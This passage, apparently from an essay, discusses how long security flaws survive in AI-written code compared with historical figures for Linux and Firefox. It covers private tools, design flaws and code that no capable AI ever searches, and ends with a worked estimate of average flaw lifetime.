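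Proofs of broader properties, such as that no visitor can read another's messages, could prevent more flaws. But someone first has to write down what the program should do in enough detail for a proof, and nobody has done this for most software.

### Where the old lifetimes apply to AI-written code

How long a flaw lasts in Linux or Firefox depends on how well it is hidden and how hard people search for it. Lifetimes measured in those projects should carry over to AI-written code if its flaws are of similar kinds and people search for them about as hard. In a large open-source project, the flaws in AI-written code are probably similar, since the model has learned from such code and the same maintainers review it. But the search is now more intense than when Alexopoulos and colleagues collected their data, so four years is probably too long an estimate for this code, at least for flaws that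 a crash reveals.

In *more views on curl vulnerabilities* (2025), Stenberg points out that flaws in curl last so long that nobody can see the effect of today's changes until many years later. He was writing about changes made by people, but the same delay applies to code written by AI.

The old lifetimes are a poor guide to private programs with few users. An employee might use AI to build a tool that lets 30 suppliers upload invoices. Nobody writes CVE entries for it, outsiders can't read its source code, and the employee may not have read it either. The suppliers mostly repeat the same few actions, so they won't expose its flaws. A flaw could easily last until the company replaces the tool.

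People used to rely on such programs being too obscure to attack. That was never very safe, and it is less safe now that attackers can search for flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a working attack by morning. The researchers also used the model on software whose source code they didn't have. The company could run the same kind of search on its invoice tool, probably for very little money, since depthfirst spent about $1,000 on all of FFmpeg. But someone has to think of running the search, and someone has to understand and fix the flaws it finds.

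Design flaws are another exception. A crash can confirm a memory error, but a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to allow to judge whether a deliberate behaviour is a flaw. If a person asked for a feature in one sentence and AI filled in the rest, there may be no record of what the feature was supposed to allow. Shellshock lasted 25 years and Log4Shell lasted eight in heavily used open-source programs, and similar mistakes in AI-written code could last as long.

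Some code may never be searched by a capable AI system because nobody pays for the search. Anthropic's scanning service is for critical projects, and AI companies restrict access to some of their strongest models. A small library maintained by one volunteer is unlikely to be a priority, even if thousands of AI-written programs have started to use it.

If programmers add 300 flaws a year to code that AI systems search constantly, and those flaws stay hidden for six months on average, 150 are hidden at any time. If they add another 200 a year to code that nobody searches, and those stay hidden for ten years on average, 2,000 are hidden there. The average lifetime across all 500 is 4.3 years, close to the old figure, although neither group's average is near four years. For the first few years, people would find mostly flaws from the first group, so judging by public records, flaws would now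 seem to last only a few months.
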